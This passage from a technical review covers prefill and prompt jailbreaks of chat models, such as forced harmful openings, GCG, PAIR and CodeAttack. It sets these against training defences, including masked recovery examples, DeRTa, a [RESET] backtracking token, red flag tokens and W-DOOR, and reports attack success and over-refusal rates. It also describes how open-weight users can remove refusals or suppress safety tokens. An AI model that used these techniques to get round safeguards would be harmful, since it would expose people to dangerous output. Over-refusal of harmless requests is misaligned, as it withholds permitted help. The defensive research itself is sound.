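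Inserting text also requires the same control over the reply as prefilling, so it gives an attacker little new ability and is useful mainly as a diagnostic. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, adding a fresh assistant header partway through a harmful reply brought refusals back, while here, adding harmful text partway through a refusal made refusals disappear. In both cases, the model's behaviour depended more on the text immediately before it than on its position in the reply.

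### Does the model stop recognising harm?

When a forced opening works, the model might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and continue anyway. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined this in four small chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations, to score each request's harmfulness at the last token of the prompt. The requests that the model answered under attack averaged 0.975 out of 1, while harmless requests averaged 0.055.

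Part of this result is guaranteed because the model represents the prompt before it reaches the reply, so forced text can't change that representation. As Kwon points out, the high scores show only that the model had represented the request as harmful before the forced opening.

A weaker opening gave more informative results, because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer the probe read. The model's representation of harm therefore still had some influence on its behavior, but a stronger opening could override it. The sample is small, and the 72% figure comes from the best-performing layer.

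It is harder to tell whether the model still represents harm while it writes the answer. At the start of the reply, the harm measure fell from 2.80 without the attack to 0.22 with it, but forcing an unrelated, harmless phrase onto the same requests lowered it even further, to −0.82. The measure apparently reflects whatever token is at that position, and Kwon draws no conclusion from the drop. Chua and colleagues provide better evidence: under some other attacks, signals of harm returned during the reply while the model kept writing. The model therefore represents the harm in the request and continues anyway, but it is less certain that it represents the harm in its own words.

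Kwon also changed the model's internal state to find where the forced opening takes effect. Adding the harm signal back over the first half of the reply (the forced tokens and about seven generated ones) restored refusals in 42% of cases. Adding it over the whole reply did no better (41%), and adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at twice the strength. These figures overstate the harm signal's role, because random changes of the same size had a third to a half of the effect in similar tests.

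A fuller change to the model's internal state worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's state when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference throughout the first half of the reply. On requests not used in the measurement, refusals rose from about zero to 74%, while a random change of equal size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A model that had begun to comply could therefore still refuse selectively if its internal state shifted far enough and early enough in the reply.

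#### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

A forced opening might work because it suppresses something that safety training built, or because language models continue text. Kwon separated these explanations by stopping the early generated tokens from attending to the forced opening. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

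Kwon repeated the test on the base version. The same change lowered harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop, from 68% to 30%. Since the base models had no safety mechanism to suppress, the forced opening must have worked mainly through ordinary text continuation. Safety training seems to affect what happens once the opening's influence weakens, when the chat model tends to fall back on refusing and the base model's answer deteriorates.

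Kwon's evidence is detailed, but it comes mostly from two small models, and the results were less clear at larger sizes. The same opening left the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 refusing 24% of the time, and cutting attention to the opening didn't reliably restore its refusals. The small models also stopped refusing after short, generic openings, which mostly failed against the large models that Struppek and colleagues tested. Larger models may have a stronger tendency to return to refusing, and Kwon's experiments can't show how that tendency works.

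The findings suggest safeguarding hosted models with a monitor that reads the model's representation of the prompt. Prefilling can't affect that representation because the forced text comes after the prompt. Kwon's probe caught every harmful request in one test with no false alarms, but the harmless requests in that test were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. On harmful requests phrased differently from its training data, the probe's average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. A monitor also can't protect an open-weight model from a user who removes it.

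### Attacks through the prompt alone

Most users of hosted models can write only the prompt, so to get a harmful answer they must first get the model to begin one. A prefill test skips that step. In the earlier notation, it measures $p(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$, the probability of continuing a harmful answer to an unaltered request. Rewriting the request changes $x$, which changes both the chance that the model begins a harmful answer and the chance that it continues one. A prefill result therefore can't be turned into a success rate for prompt attacks.

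Some prompt attacks exploit the same weakness. GCG, for example, searches automatically for text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. In 2024 tests by Qi and colleagues, GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36.5% of HEx-PHI requests. Repeatedly sampling replies with different randomness settings succeeded on 54.9%, without a special prompt or prefill. A provider that stops accepting prefills therefore blocks only one way to make a model begin a harmful reply.

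Other prompt attacks disguise the request, so the model may not represent it as harmful. A prefill test that uses plainly worded requests doesn't measure robustness to these attacks. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, show that robustness to prefilling and robustness to disguised requests can differ widely. They start from the observation that removing a single direction from a model's internal representations often stops it from refusing, and that six different prompt attacks all weaken the model's activity along that direction. Their training method finds such a direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this up to ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time, so that the model has to develop several independent ways of refusing.

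The training examples are ordinary refusals, with no harmful text at the start of the reply. Coalson and Hong tested five models with forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens and found that the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5% at every length. Training on ordinary refusals can therefore help a model recover from harmful openings that were absent from the training data, at least when the training also disrupts the model's usual way of refusing. But Llama-3-8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%, accounting for roughly four fifths of the 21.7% average.

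The same Llama-3-8B was the most robust of the five trained models against the six prompt attacks, although it ranked last on the prefill test. Its average success rate for the prompt attacks fell from 10.9% before training to 0.5% after. Gemma-2-9B resisted forced openings, but one attack that disguises the request still succeeded against it 21.5% of the time. A developer who ran only one of the two kinds of test would therefore have gotten an incomplete picture of how safe these models were.

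Testing prefills and prompt attacks separately can also miss the effect of combining them. Xue and colleagues used a judge model to score attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with a second set of harmful requests. A prefill alone succeeded 10% of the time, and adding one of three known prompt attacks raised the rate to between 60% and 80%. All the rates without a defence in that comparison are multiples of ten, so they are probably rough, but rounding can't explain such a large increase.

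## Training a model to recover without imitating harm

Forced openings succeed largely because ordinary refusal data never place the model partway through a harmful answer. Trainers can add recovery examples, in which the assistant's reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Response-only loss would train the model to imitate the harmful part as well as the refusal. Trainers therefore mask the harmful part from the loss, so that the model uses it as context and learns only the switch to a refusal.

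### What the mask changes

In the schematic example below, H1, H2 and H3 stand for the first three tokens of a harmful answer.

| Token | Role | Weight | What loss on this token teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| the harmful request, with markers | context | 0 | to write the request |
| the markers that open the assistant's turn | context | 0 | to write the markers |
| H1 | context | 0 | to begin a harmful answer |
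| H2 | context | 0 | to continue after one harmful token |
| H3 | context | 0 | to continue after two harmful tokens |
| I | target | 1 | to turn to a refusal after three harmful tokens |
| cannot | target | 1 | to carry on with the refusal |
| help | target | 1 | to carry on with the refusal |
| the marker that closes the turn | target | 1 | to stop |

Let $x$ be the request, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ the refusal. The masked loss is $-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$. Without the mask, the loss gains a second term, $-\log p_\theta(h_{\le k} \mid x)$, which trains the model to begin the harmful answer. Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals would minimise the same term over the whole answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 complete harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.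 Unmasked recovery examples would presumably do less damage, since they also contain refusals.

The mask also changes what a perfectly trained model would do. Suppose half the examples refuse at once and the other half begin with 1 to 100 harmful tokens, with all lengths equally likely. Without a mask, a model that reproduced these data would begin half its replies to harmful requests with harmful text. It would switch to a refusal 1% of the time after one harmful token and about 2% of the time after fifty. Replies that began harmfully would contain about 50 harmful tokens on average. With the mask, the first target in every example is the start of a refusal, so the model learns to refuse immediately or, if something has forced harmful text into the reply, at the next token.

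### The first recovery examples

Qi and colleagues used this mix of lengths in 2024. They built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The number of harmful tokens, $k$, was zero half the time and otherwise anywhere from 1 to 100. Since Meta hadn't released the pipeline it used to align Llama 2, they couldn't repeat the safety training from scratch, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further with the loss

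$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr].$$

In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary Alpaca instruction and $y'$ is the original chat model's reply to it. The model already predicts these replies well, so they produce little gradient at first. They mainly limit changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

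| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill curve became almost flat, and the KL divergence from the base model rose sharply at later positions in harmful answers. Alignment had become deeper by both measures. The model also resisted GCG and repeated sampling better, although neither appeared in its training data. GCG still succeeded on nearly one in five requests.

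On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That suggests ordinary replies were nearly as good as before, but the test doesn't focus on harmless requests that look harmful, so it is a poor check for over-refusal.

All the forced openings in this test were within the range of lengths used in training. Lyu and colleagues later trained a model with prefixes of exactly 50 harmful tokens and tested other lengths. The attack success rate was 3.8% with 25 forced tokens, 13.2% with 75 and 20.9% with 100. Recovery weakened at the longer lengths but remained much better than with ordinary refusal training, which left the rate at 84.3% with 100 tokens.

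### A refusal target at every harmful position

A recovery example of this kind contains only one turn from harm to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which adds many more. Its loss on the safety data has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Bigr]$$

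The first term is a masked recovery example, in which the harmful answer is cut off at a random point anywhere along its length. The paper explains that applying loss to the harmful prefix would encourage the model to write harmful text deliberately before turning safe.

The second term, Reinforced Transition Optimization, trains the model to predict "sorry" wherever the data continue with a harmful token. A mask would only remove the loss at those positions. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 places to learn to start refusing. The extra targets add little computation, because a transformer in training predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

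Yuan and colleagues started from base models, so earlier safety training couldn't account for the results. They combined 60,000 ordinary examples with 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, and a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model they had fine-tuned to misbehave wrote the harmful ones. They judged the results by hand. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-70B. CodeAttack hides a request inside a programming task, PAIR has another language model reword the request, and CompletingAttack presents the request as text to complete instead of a chat message. The last column averages these three attacks and three others.

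| Safety training | CodeAttack | PAIR | CompletingAttack | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Masked prefixes only | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Masked prefixes helped greatly against CompletingAttack but not against CodeAttack or PAIR. The small increases on those two were four replies out of 200 and one out of 50, so they are probably noise. In CodeAttack, the harmful content appears only as the model completes the program, in a format unlike the harmful answers used in training. Learning to switch to a refusal at one point per example apparently didn't carry over to that format, while learning to switch at every position did.

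The researchers also used the harmful answers in direct preference optimization (DPO) to see whether those answers alone explained the gain. DPO lowered the success of most attacks but didn't help with CodeAttack. The second term changes both where the model learns to refuse and how much total weight the refusal targets carry, because it sums over every token of a long answer. The ablation doesn't show which of these changes matters, but spreading the same total weight over fewer positions would.

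The DeRTa models learned to refuse later in a reply. After ordinary safety training, 20% of the refusal words in safe replies came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% for the DeRTa variants. With "sorry" targets at every position, 22.3% of replies had a refusal word after the thirtieth token. A late apology could still follow dangerous instructions, so Yuan and colleagues rescored the replies under a stricter rule that counted any harmful step as a failure. The success rates hardly changed, because the models mostly stopped before giving the harmful steps.

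#### The cost in harmless requests

The 70-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its general ability, with its average across three helpfulness scores falling from 81.9 to 81.4. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, an increase that the helpfulness scores alone would not have revealed.

The loss may be the reason, because it trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in thousands of harmful answers, even where the words are ordinary. The 60,000 ordinary examples counteract this, but probably few of them resemble a harmful request closely enough to teach the model the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

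Adding 200 borderline examples brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, slightly below where it began. The average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the 70.6% after ordinary training. However, the added examples came from XSTest, and the rest of XSTest was the test set, so the repair may work less well on other kinds of borderline requests.

### A token that discards the reply

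Even a successful recovery leaves the harmful beginning on the user's screen. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a special token, [RESET], that the model can produce at any point in a reply to withdraw what it has written so far. The serving software then removes everything up to and including that token from the reply the user sees. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

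The first training stage used the usual mask, which excludes context from the loss. The researchers cut an unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier flagged the resulting piece as unsafe. That piece became context, and the targets were [RESET] followed by a safe reply. They also added ordinary safe replies without a reset, and enough general conversations that safety data made up about a tenth of the mix.

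Masked fine-tuning barely worked. In tests with 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B produced [RESET] in 0.2% of its replies and Gemma-2-2B in 2.4%. This was partly because most replies were safe from the start, so there was nothing to withdraw. But 4.8% of the Llama model's replies were still unsafe, so even if every reset followed unsafe text, the model withdrew only about one in 25 of the replies that had turned unsafe.

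Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. One likely factor is that the model at first gives the unfamiliar [RESET] token almost no probability, and the 1,367 safety examples contain just one reset each. The models in DeRTa and in Qi and colleagues' experiment only had to produce ordinary refusal words, and Llama-2-7B-Chat had already learned to open with them. The unsafe pieces also came from an existing dataset, so they may not have resembled the unsafe text the models wrote themselves.

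A second stage of DPO raised the reset rates to 49.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Gemma. In one kind of training pair, the worse reply is an unsafe reply in full, and the better one is the beginning of that reply followed by [RESET] and a safe reply. If $u$ is the shared unsafe beginning, $c$ its harmful continuation and $r$ the safe reply, the quantity that DPO tries to increase depends on

$$\log p_\theta(u, \text{[RESET]}, r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(u, c \mid x) = \log p_\theta(\text{[RESET]}, r \mid x, u) - \log p_\theta(c \mid x, u).$$

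Both replies begin with $u$, so its probability cancels, which masks the unsafe beginning automatically. Training on this kind of pair also lowers the probability of the whole harmful continuation, whereas masked fine-tuning lowers the probability of alternatives to [RESET] only at the point where the reset should come.

| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe replies, ordinary training | Unsafe replies, with backtracking |
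|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% |

After DPO, prefill attacks on the Llama model succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% without backtracking, and the model reset in 98.9% of cases. GCG's success rate fell from 62.5% to 16.5%. A version of GCG built to find prompts that suppress [RESET] succeeded 21.0% of the time. AutoDAN, an attack whose long prompts resemble hand-written ones, still succeeded on 37.0% of requests for Llama and 60.0% for Gemma.

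Both models now reset far more often than they used to give unsafe replies, so many resets must have discarded harmless text. A second kind of DPO pair was meant to discourage this, but it penalised only resets from a safe beginning to an unsafe reply, not resets from one safe reply to another. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first usable word, but in ordinary use the models hardly ever reset.

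This protection depends on who controls the software. A provider can hide the deleted text and stop users from suppressing the [RESET] token, but someone running an open-weight model can read everything before the token and set its probability to zero.

### Repairing part of a reply

When a long, useful reply contains one harmful sentence, starting again discards the useful text too. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to repair only that sentence. After the harmful passage, the model produces a backtrack token, copies the passage, produces a replace token, and writes a safe substitute. On HEx-PHI requests where the reply was forced to open with harmful text, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave unsafe continuations 61% to 77% of the time, compared with 5% to 6.3% for the BSAFE versions.

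The researchers mask the original passage but train the model on the copy, so it still practises writing harmful text. It does so only after the backtrack token and with the same words already in context, which is probably much less dangerous than learning to write them unprompted. Still, this loss doesn't fit the paper's statement that training doesn't teach the model to generate the harmful parts.

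Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, train a model to mark harmful text for deletion without repeating it. The model names the type of violation, then produces a token for the number of tokens to delete. For supervised training, the researchers insert harmful passages into good answers, so they know how much to remove and how the answer should continue. Their formula for the training input omits the harmful passage, presumably by mistake, because the model would then have nothing to count.

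Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model checking the replies. A safe reply earns +1, and so does an unsafe reply that the model repairs well. An unsafe reply without a repair earns −1, a poor repair −0.2, and an unnecessary deletion −0.5. The earlier DPO pairs did not penalise unnecessary deletions.

Attacks that forced harmful text into the middle of a reply succeeded 3% to 6% of the time after supervised training alone, and adding reinforcement learning didn't improve on that, with a rate of 3% to 7%. But reinforcement learning did help on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where it lowered the success rate from 14–17% to 1–2%. Masked examples seem to prepare a model well for harmful text that someone else supplies, while training on its own replies helps it correct its own mistakes.

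Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to begin a harmful response, but their ablation supports this only modestly. When they blocked the deletion tokens at test time, the success rate on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% of a model given reinforcement learning without backtracking. Most of the benefit therefore came from recovery. Their results for GCG and varied sampling are harder to use because the baseline rates match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Elsewhere in their paper, Sel and colleagues test Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, not Llama 2.

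*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to reasoning models that start from unsafe reasoning supplied by a smaller model. The model has to abandon that reasoning to give a safe answer. When every safety prompt came with unsafe reasoning, the model scored lower on safety than when only some did, because it no longer learned to start safely by itself. The same concern justifies keeping $k=0$ in half of Qi and colleagues' examples. When the supplied reasoning was safe instead, the model did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because it had nothing to correct.

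A model can recover by moving towards a safe answer instead of a refusal. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reword each harmful request into a harmless one and have a model answer it. They then train the internal representations at harmful positions to move towards those of the safe answer. They aim to avoid depending on a single refusal mechanism that an attacker could disable.

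### Training against insertions

Recovery examples usually put the harmful text at the start of the reply, but a harmful passage can also redirect a refusal already under way, as described in the previous section. Lyu and colleagues used three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat to test whether training on harmful prefixes covers that case. Clean training used ordinary refusals, prefix training put 50 harmful tokens before each refusal, and insertion training put them after part of a refusal. All three weighted the safety loss and a loss on ordinary instructions equally.

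Insertion training searches for the most damaging place to insert the text. For each example, it tries 32 random cut-off points in the refusal and adds the harmful tokens at each. It then scores every candidate by

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(h_{q+1:q+n} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{s \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{|s|}\log p_\theta(s \mid \tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is everything in the model's context, including the $q=50$ inserted tokens. The first term measures how likely the model is to write the next $n$ harmful tokens. The second measures how likely it is to start the most probable of the four short refusals in $\mathcal{R}$. Training uses the candidate with the highest score. The partial refusal and the harmful text are context, and the target is the original refusal from its first word.

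| Training | 25 tokens inserted | 100 tokens inserted | 25 tokens as prefix | 100 tokens as prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Prefix | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Prefix training transferred fairly well to insertions, cutting the rate at 25 tokens from 76.6% to 18.4%. Insertion training cut it to 2.7% and did about as well as prefix training on the longer forced openings. It may have done slightly worse on the shorter ones, though results varied by a point or two between runs.

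With 100 harmful tokens, the insertion-trained model was also much safer when part of a refusal came first (5.9%) than when the reply began with the harmful text (21.2%). For the clean model, the partial refusal made no measurable difference. Insertion training may have taught the model to resume an interrupted refusal.

Searching responses for refusal phrases probably exaggerates these gaps, because insertion training teaches the model to restart the refusal from its opening words, while a clean model may resume its explanation. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on insertions at random positions, so it can't show how much searching for the worst position adds.

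Further tests make it less likely that scoring alone explains the result. Insertion training lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from 34.5% on the original chat model to 2.5%, and that of PAIR attacks from 7.5% to 1.0%.

### Evidence for the mask itself

All these methods keep the original harmful text out of the ordinary loss, and several of the papers explain why, but no published experiment appears to have tested this choice directly. A direct test would train two models on the same recovery examples, one with loss on the harmful prefix and one without, and compare how often each begins a harmful answer and how often it recovers. The argument for masking the prefix follows clearly from how the loss works, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

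The closest comparison comes from pretraining. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), Wang, Finlayson and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They trained one version with ordinary loss on every token. For another, they masked the loss on every sentence that a classifier rated as possibly or definitely toxic, but kept those sentences in context.

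The unmasked version wrote significantly more toxic text. The masked version was also better at recognising toxicity, according to a simple classifier trained on its internal representations. A third version, which was given only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, did not improve at this, so the improvement depended on including the toxic text. The masked version kept its advantage after instruction tuning. These results support the idea that a model can learn from harmful text without learning to write it. However, the toxic sentences were followed by more Reddit text rather than refusals, and the study did not measure recovery or compliance with harmful requests.

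Wang and colleagues also tried a more aggressive alternative to masking, unlikelihood loss, which uses $-\log(1-p)$ for each toxic token to push its probability $p$ down. The model trained this way also produced less toxic text than the unmasked model, but it was worse than the masked model at predicting harmless Reddit text. Penalising harmful tokens can therefore make a model worse at predicting harmless text in a similar style. A recovery method should avoid this effect so that it doesn't increase over-refusal.

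Sel and colleagues also trained on the same data with the older BSAFE format, which includes the harmful copy among the targets. Attacks then succeeded 17% to 22% of the time, against 14% to 17% with the format that only counts tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence because copying and counting are different tasks, so the extra loss on harmful text may not have caused the higher success rate.

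#### Red flag tokens

A model could also mark harmful text without changing it. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a model to produce a special token whenever its reply is harmful or about to become so. The provider blocks any reply that contains the token.

Up to a randomly chosen point in the harmful answer, the loss trains the model to predict the flag at each position, with the harmful tokens as context, much as DeRTa trains a model to predict "sorry". For the rest of the answer, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, and a similar penalty applies to harmless conversations. No part of the loss makes harmful text more or less likely than it already was, so the method can't protect an open-weight model, whose user can ignore the flag.

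The method worked well for a hosted model. On three small chat models, it stopped nearly all prefill and repeated-sampling attacks with little loss of general ability. A reply counted as stopped if the model refused or if the flag's probability passed a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model.

One baseline always puts the flag at the start of the reply and applies ordinary loss to the harmful answer that follows. It stopped prefills and repeated sampling about as well as the masked method, but it detected harmful replies much less reliably after the model had been fine-tuned to misbehave. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the baseline changes the position of the flag as well as the loss, and either could explain the difference. The scoring also doesn't measure the damage a mask is supposed to prevent, because a model that had become more willing to write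 harmful answers would still pass if it flagged them.

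## Giving some refusal tokens and examples more weight

Recovery examples change the situations in which a model learns to refuse. A trainer can also keep the same examples and change how much each target token counts in the loss. The usual aim is to give more weight to the tokens that decide whether a reply is a refusal, such as "cannot", and less to tokens that only finish the sentence.

Some weights depend only on a token's position in the reply. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFEPATH, which is an extreme case because it puts loss on a short safety primer and masks the rest. Trainers can also use position weights to protect an aligned model during later fine-tuning. Another option is to weight the words on a fixed list, such as "sorry", wherever they occur. A list is easy to apply, but it misses refusals in unexpected wording or other languages,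 and a word like "cannot" also appears in ordinary answers. To account for context, a trainer can have a second model judge how much each token matters. Trainers can also weight whole examples, so that every token of a refusal counts for more or less than every token of an ordinary answer.

### W-DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, developed W-DOOR, which takes its token weights from a second model. The method grew out of a criticism of direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $\rho_s$ be the refusal's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, and let $\rho_h$ be the same ratio for the harmful answer. A DPO step pushes the refusal up and the harmful answer down, both with a strength proportional to

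$$\frac{1}{1 + (\rho_s / \rho_h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. This factor starts at 0.5. If the harmful answer becomes 10,000 times less likely, the factor falls to about 0.01, even if the refusal is no likelier than before. A 100-token answer reaches that point when each of its tokens becomes about 9% less likely. DPO can therefore almost stop training the refusal before the model has learned to refuse.

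The researchers replaced DPO with two separate losses. One is ordinary cross-entropy on recovery examples, which keeps training the refusal until the refusal itself is likely. The other is an unlearning loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer and fades as that probability falls. They call the combination DOOR. W-DOOR adds a weight for each refusal token:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{p_{\text{safer}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

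Here $y_t$ is the refusal token and $c_t$ is everything before it, including any harmful opening. The ratio compares the token's probability under a safer model with its probability under a reference model, and $\tau$ controls how widely the weights vary. With $\tau = 5$, ratios of 100 and 0.1 give weights of about 2.5 and 0.63, so a thousandfold difference in ratio becomes about a fourfold difference in weight.

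The table applies the formula to part of a refusal that follows harmful text, using invented probabilities. The error is one minus the token's probability under the model being trained, which is assumed to start as a copy of the reference model.

| Token | Safer model | Reference model | Ratio | Weight | Error at the start | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.995 | 2.50 |
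| cannot | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| help | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The word "I" accounts for 46% of the total error without the weights and 70% with them. A token can only have a ratio of 100 if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.01 or less, so the highest weights go to tokens that already get large updates at the start of training. The weights don't change during training, so these tokens keep their extra weight after their errors have shrunk.

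#### What the weights added

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B chat models on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary Alpaca examples, multiplying the safety loss by 0.2 and the ordinary loss by 0.8. The table gives the results for Llama. In the multi-turn attack, the user works up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Training | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
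|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR (recovery and unlearning) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR (with token weights) | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Prefill attack success fell by a total of 51.3 percentage points. Recovery examples account for 47.6 of those points, unlearning for 1.6 and token weights for 2.1. Even so, the weights stopped more than a third of the prefill attacks that still worked against DOOR. They made no difference to GCG attacks and little to AutoDAN attacks. The researchers built both sets of attack prompts against the original model, so neither result covers an attacker who adapts to the trained model.

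Llama's improvement on multi-turn attacks amounts to about four of 94 test conversations. Gemma improved much more on that test, from 52.5% to 34.7%, but its prefill rate was already 0.9% under DOOR and fell only to 0.5%.

Even the comparison between DOOR and W-DOOR may not isolate the effect of the weights, because in the paper's loss formulas DOOR applies unlearning to the harmful answer as a whole, while W-DOOR applies it token by token.

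With the weights, over-refusal on XSTest also rose from 40.7% to 44.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some harmful answers begin with harmless text, so a recovery example cut off early can teach the model to refuse after harmless words. Extra weight on the switch to a refusal would reinforce that mistake. The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper gives the same two figures for Gemma and reports testing 350 safe prompts when XSTest has only 250.

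#### Whether the weights inherit DPO's shallowness

In practice, the safer model that supplies the weights is trained with DPO, the method W-DOOR is meant to improve on. The team's own measurements show that DPO changes predictions mainly at the first few tokens. Further into a refusal, the DPO model and the reference model should therefore mostly agree, so the ratios and weights should both be near 1. Weights near 1 don't emphasise the later tokens, but they do keep them in the loss.

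A more serious problem is that DPO made refusals after harmful text less likely, on average, than under the original model. If the DPO model used to compute the weights did the same, the typical refusal token would get a weight below 1 in the situations where the model needs to learn recovery. The weights could still help by favouring some tokens over others. The researchers found that the weights on recovery examples did emphasise words such as "cannot", with some noise, but that on refusals without a harmful opening they mostly did not emphasise the meaningful words.

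The finished W-DOOR model diverged from the original model more than the DPO model did, and more evenly across positions, so it was not shallow by the KL measure. But plain training on recovery examples also produced a fairly even profile, so the depth may have come from the data. The results hardly changed when the team varied $\tau$, replaced the formula with one that limits the weights to between 0 and 1, or used a jailbroken model as the reference. Either the method is robust to these choices or the exact weights don't matter much. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each refusal would help show which is true.

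### Weights for multilingual safety

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data, such as Javanese. Qin, Wang and colleagues use two copies of the same model to extend its English refusals to other languages (*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, 2026). The teacher copy receives the request in both languages, with an instruction to reason in English, while the student receives it only in the other language. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so nobody has to write refusals in each language.

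The researchers weight each token from both copies' perspectives:

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\bigl(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\bigr)$$

$H_t$ measures the teacher's uncertainty as the entropy over its 32 most likely next tokens, so the first factor is high when the teacher is confident. In the second factor, $p_S(y_t^*)$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's top choice. If the first factor is 0.9, a student probability of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.72 and a student probability of 0.95 gives 0.045. The researchers then rescale the weights to average 1 over each reply, so unlike W-DOOR's weights, they can't make one reply count more than another.

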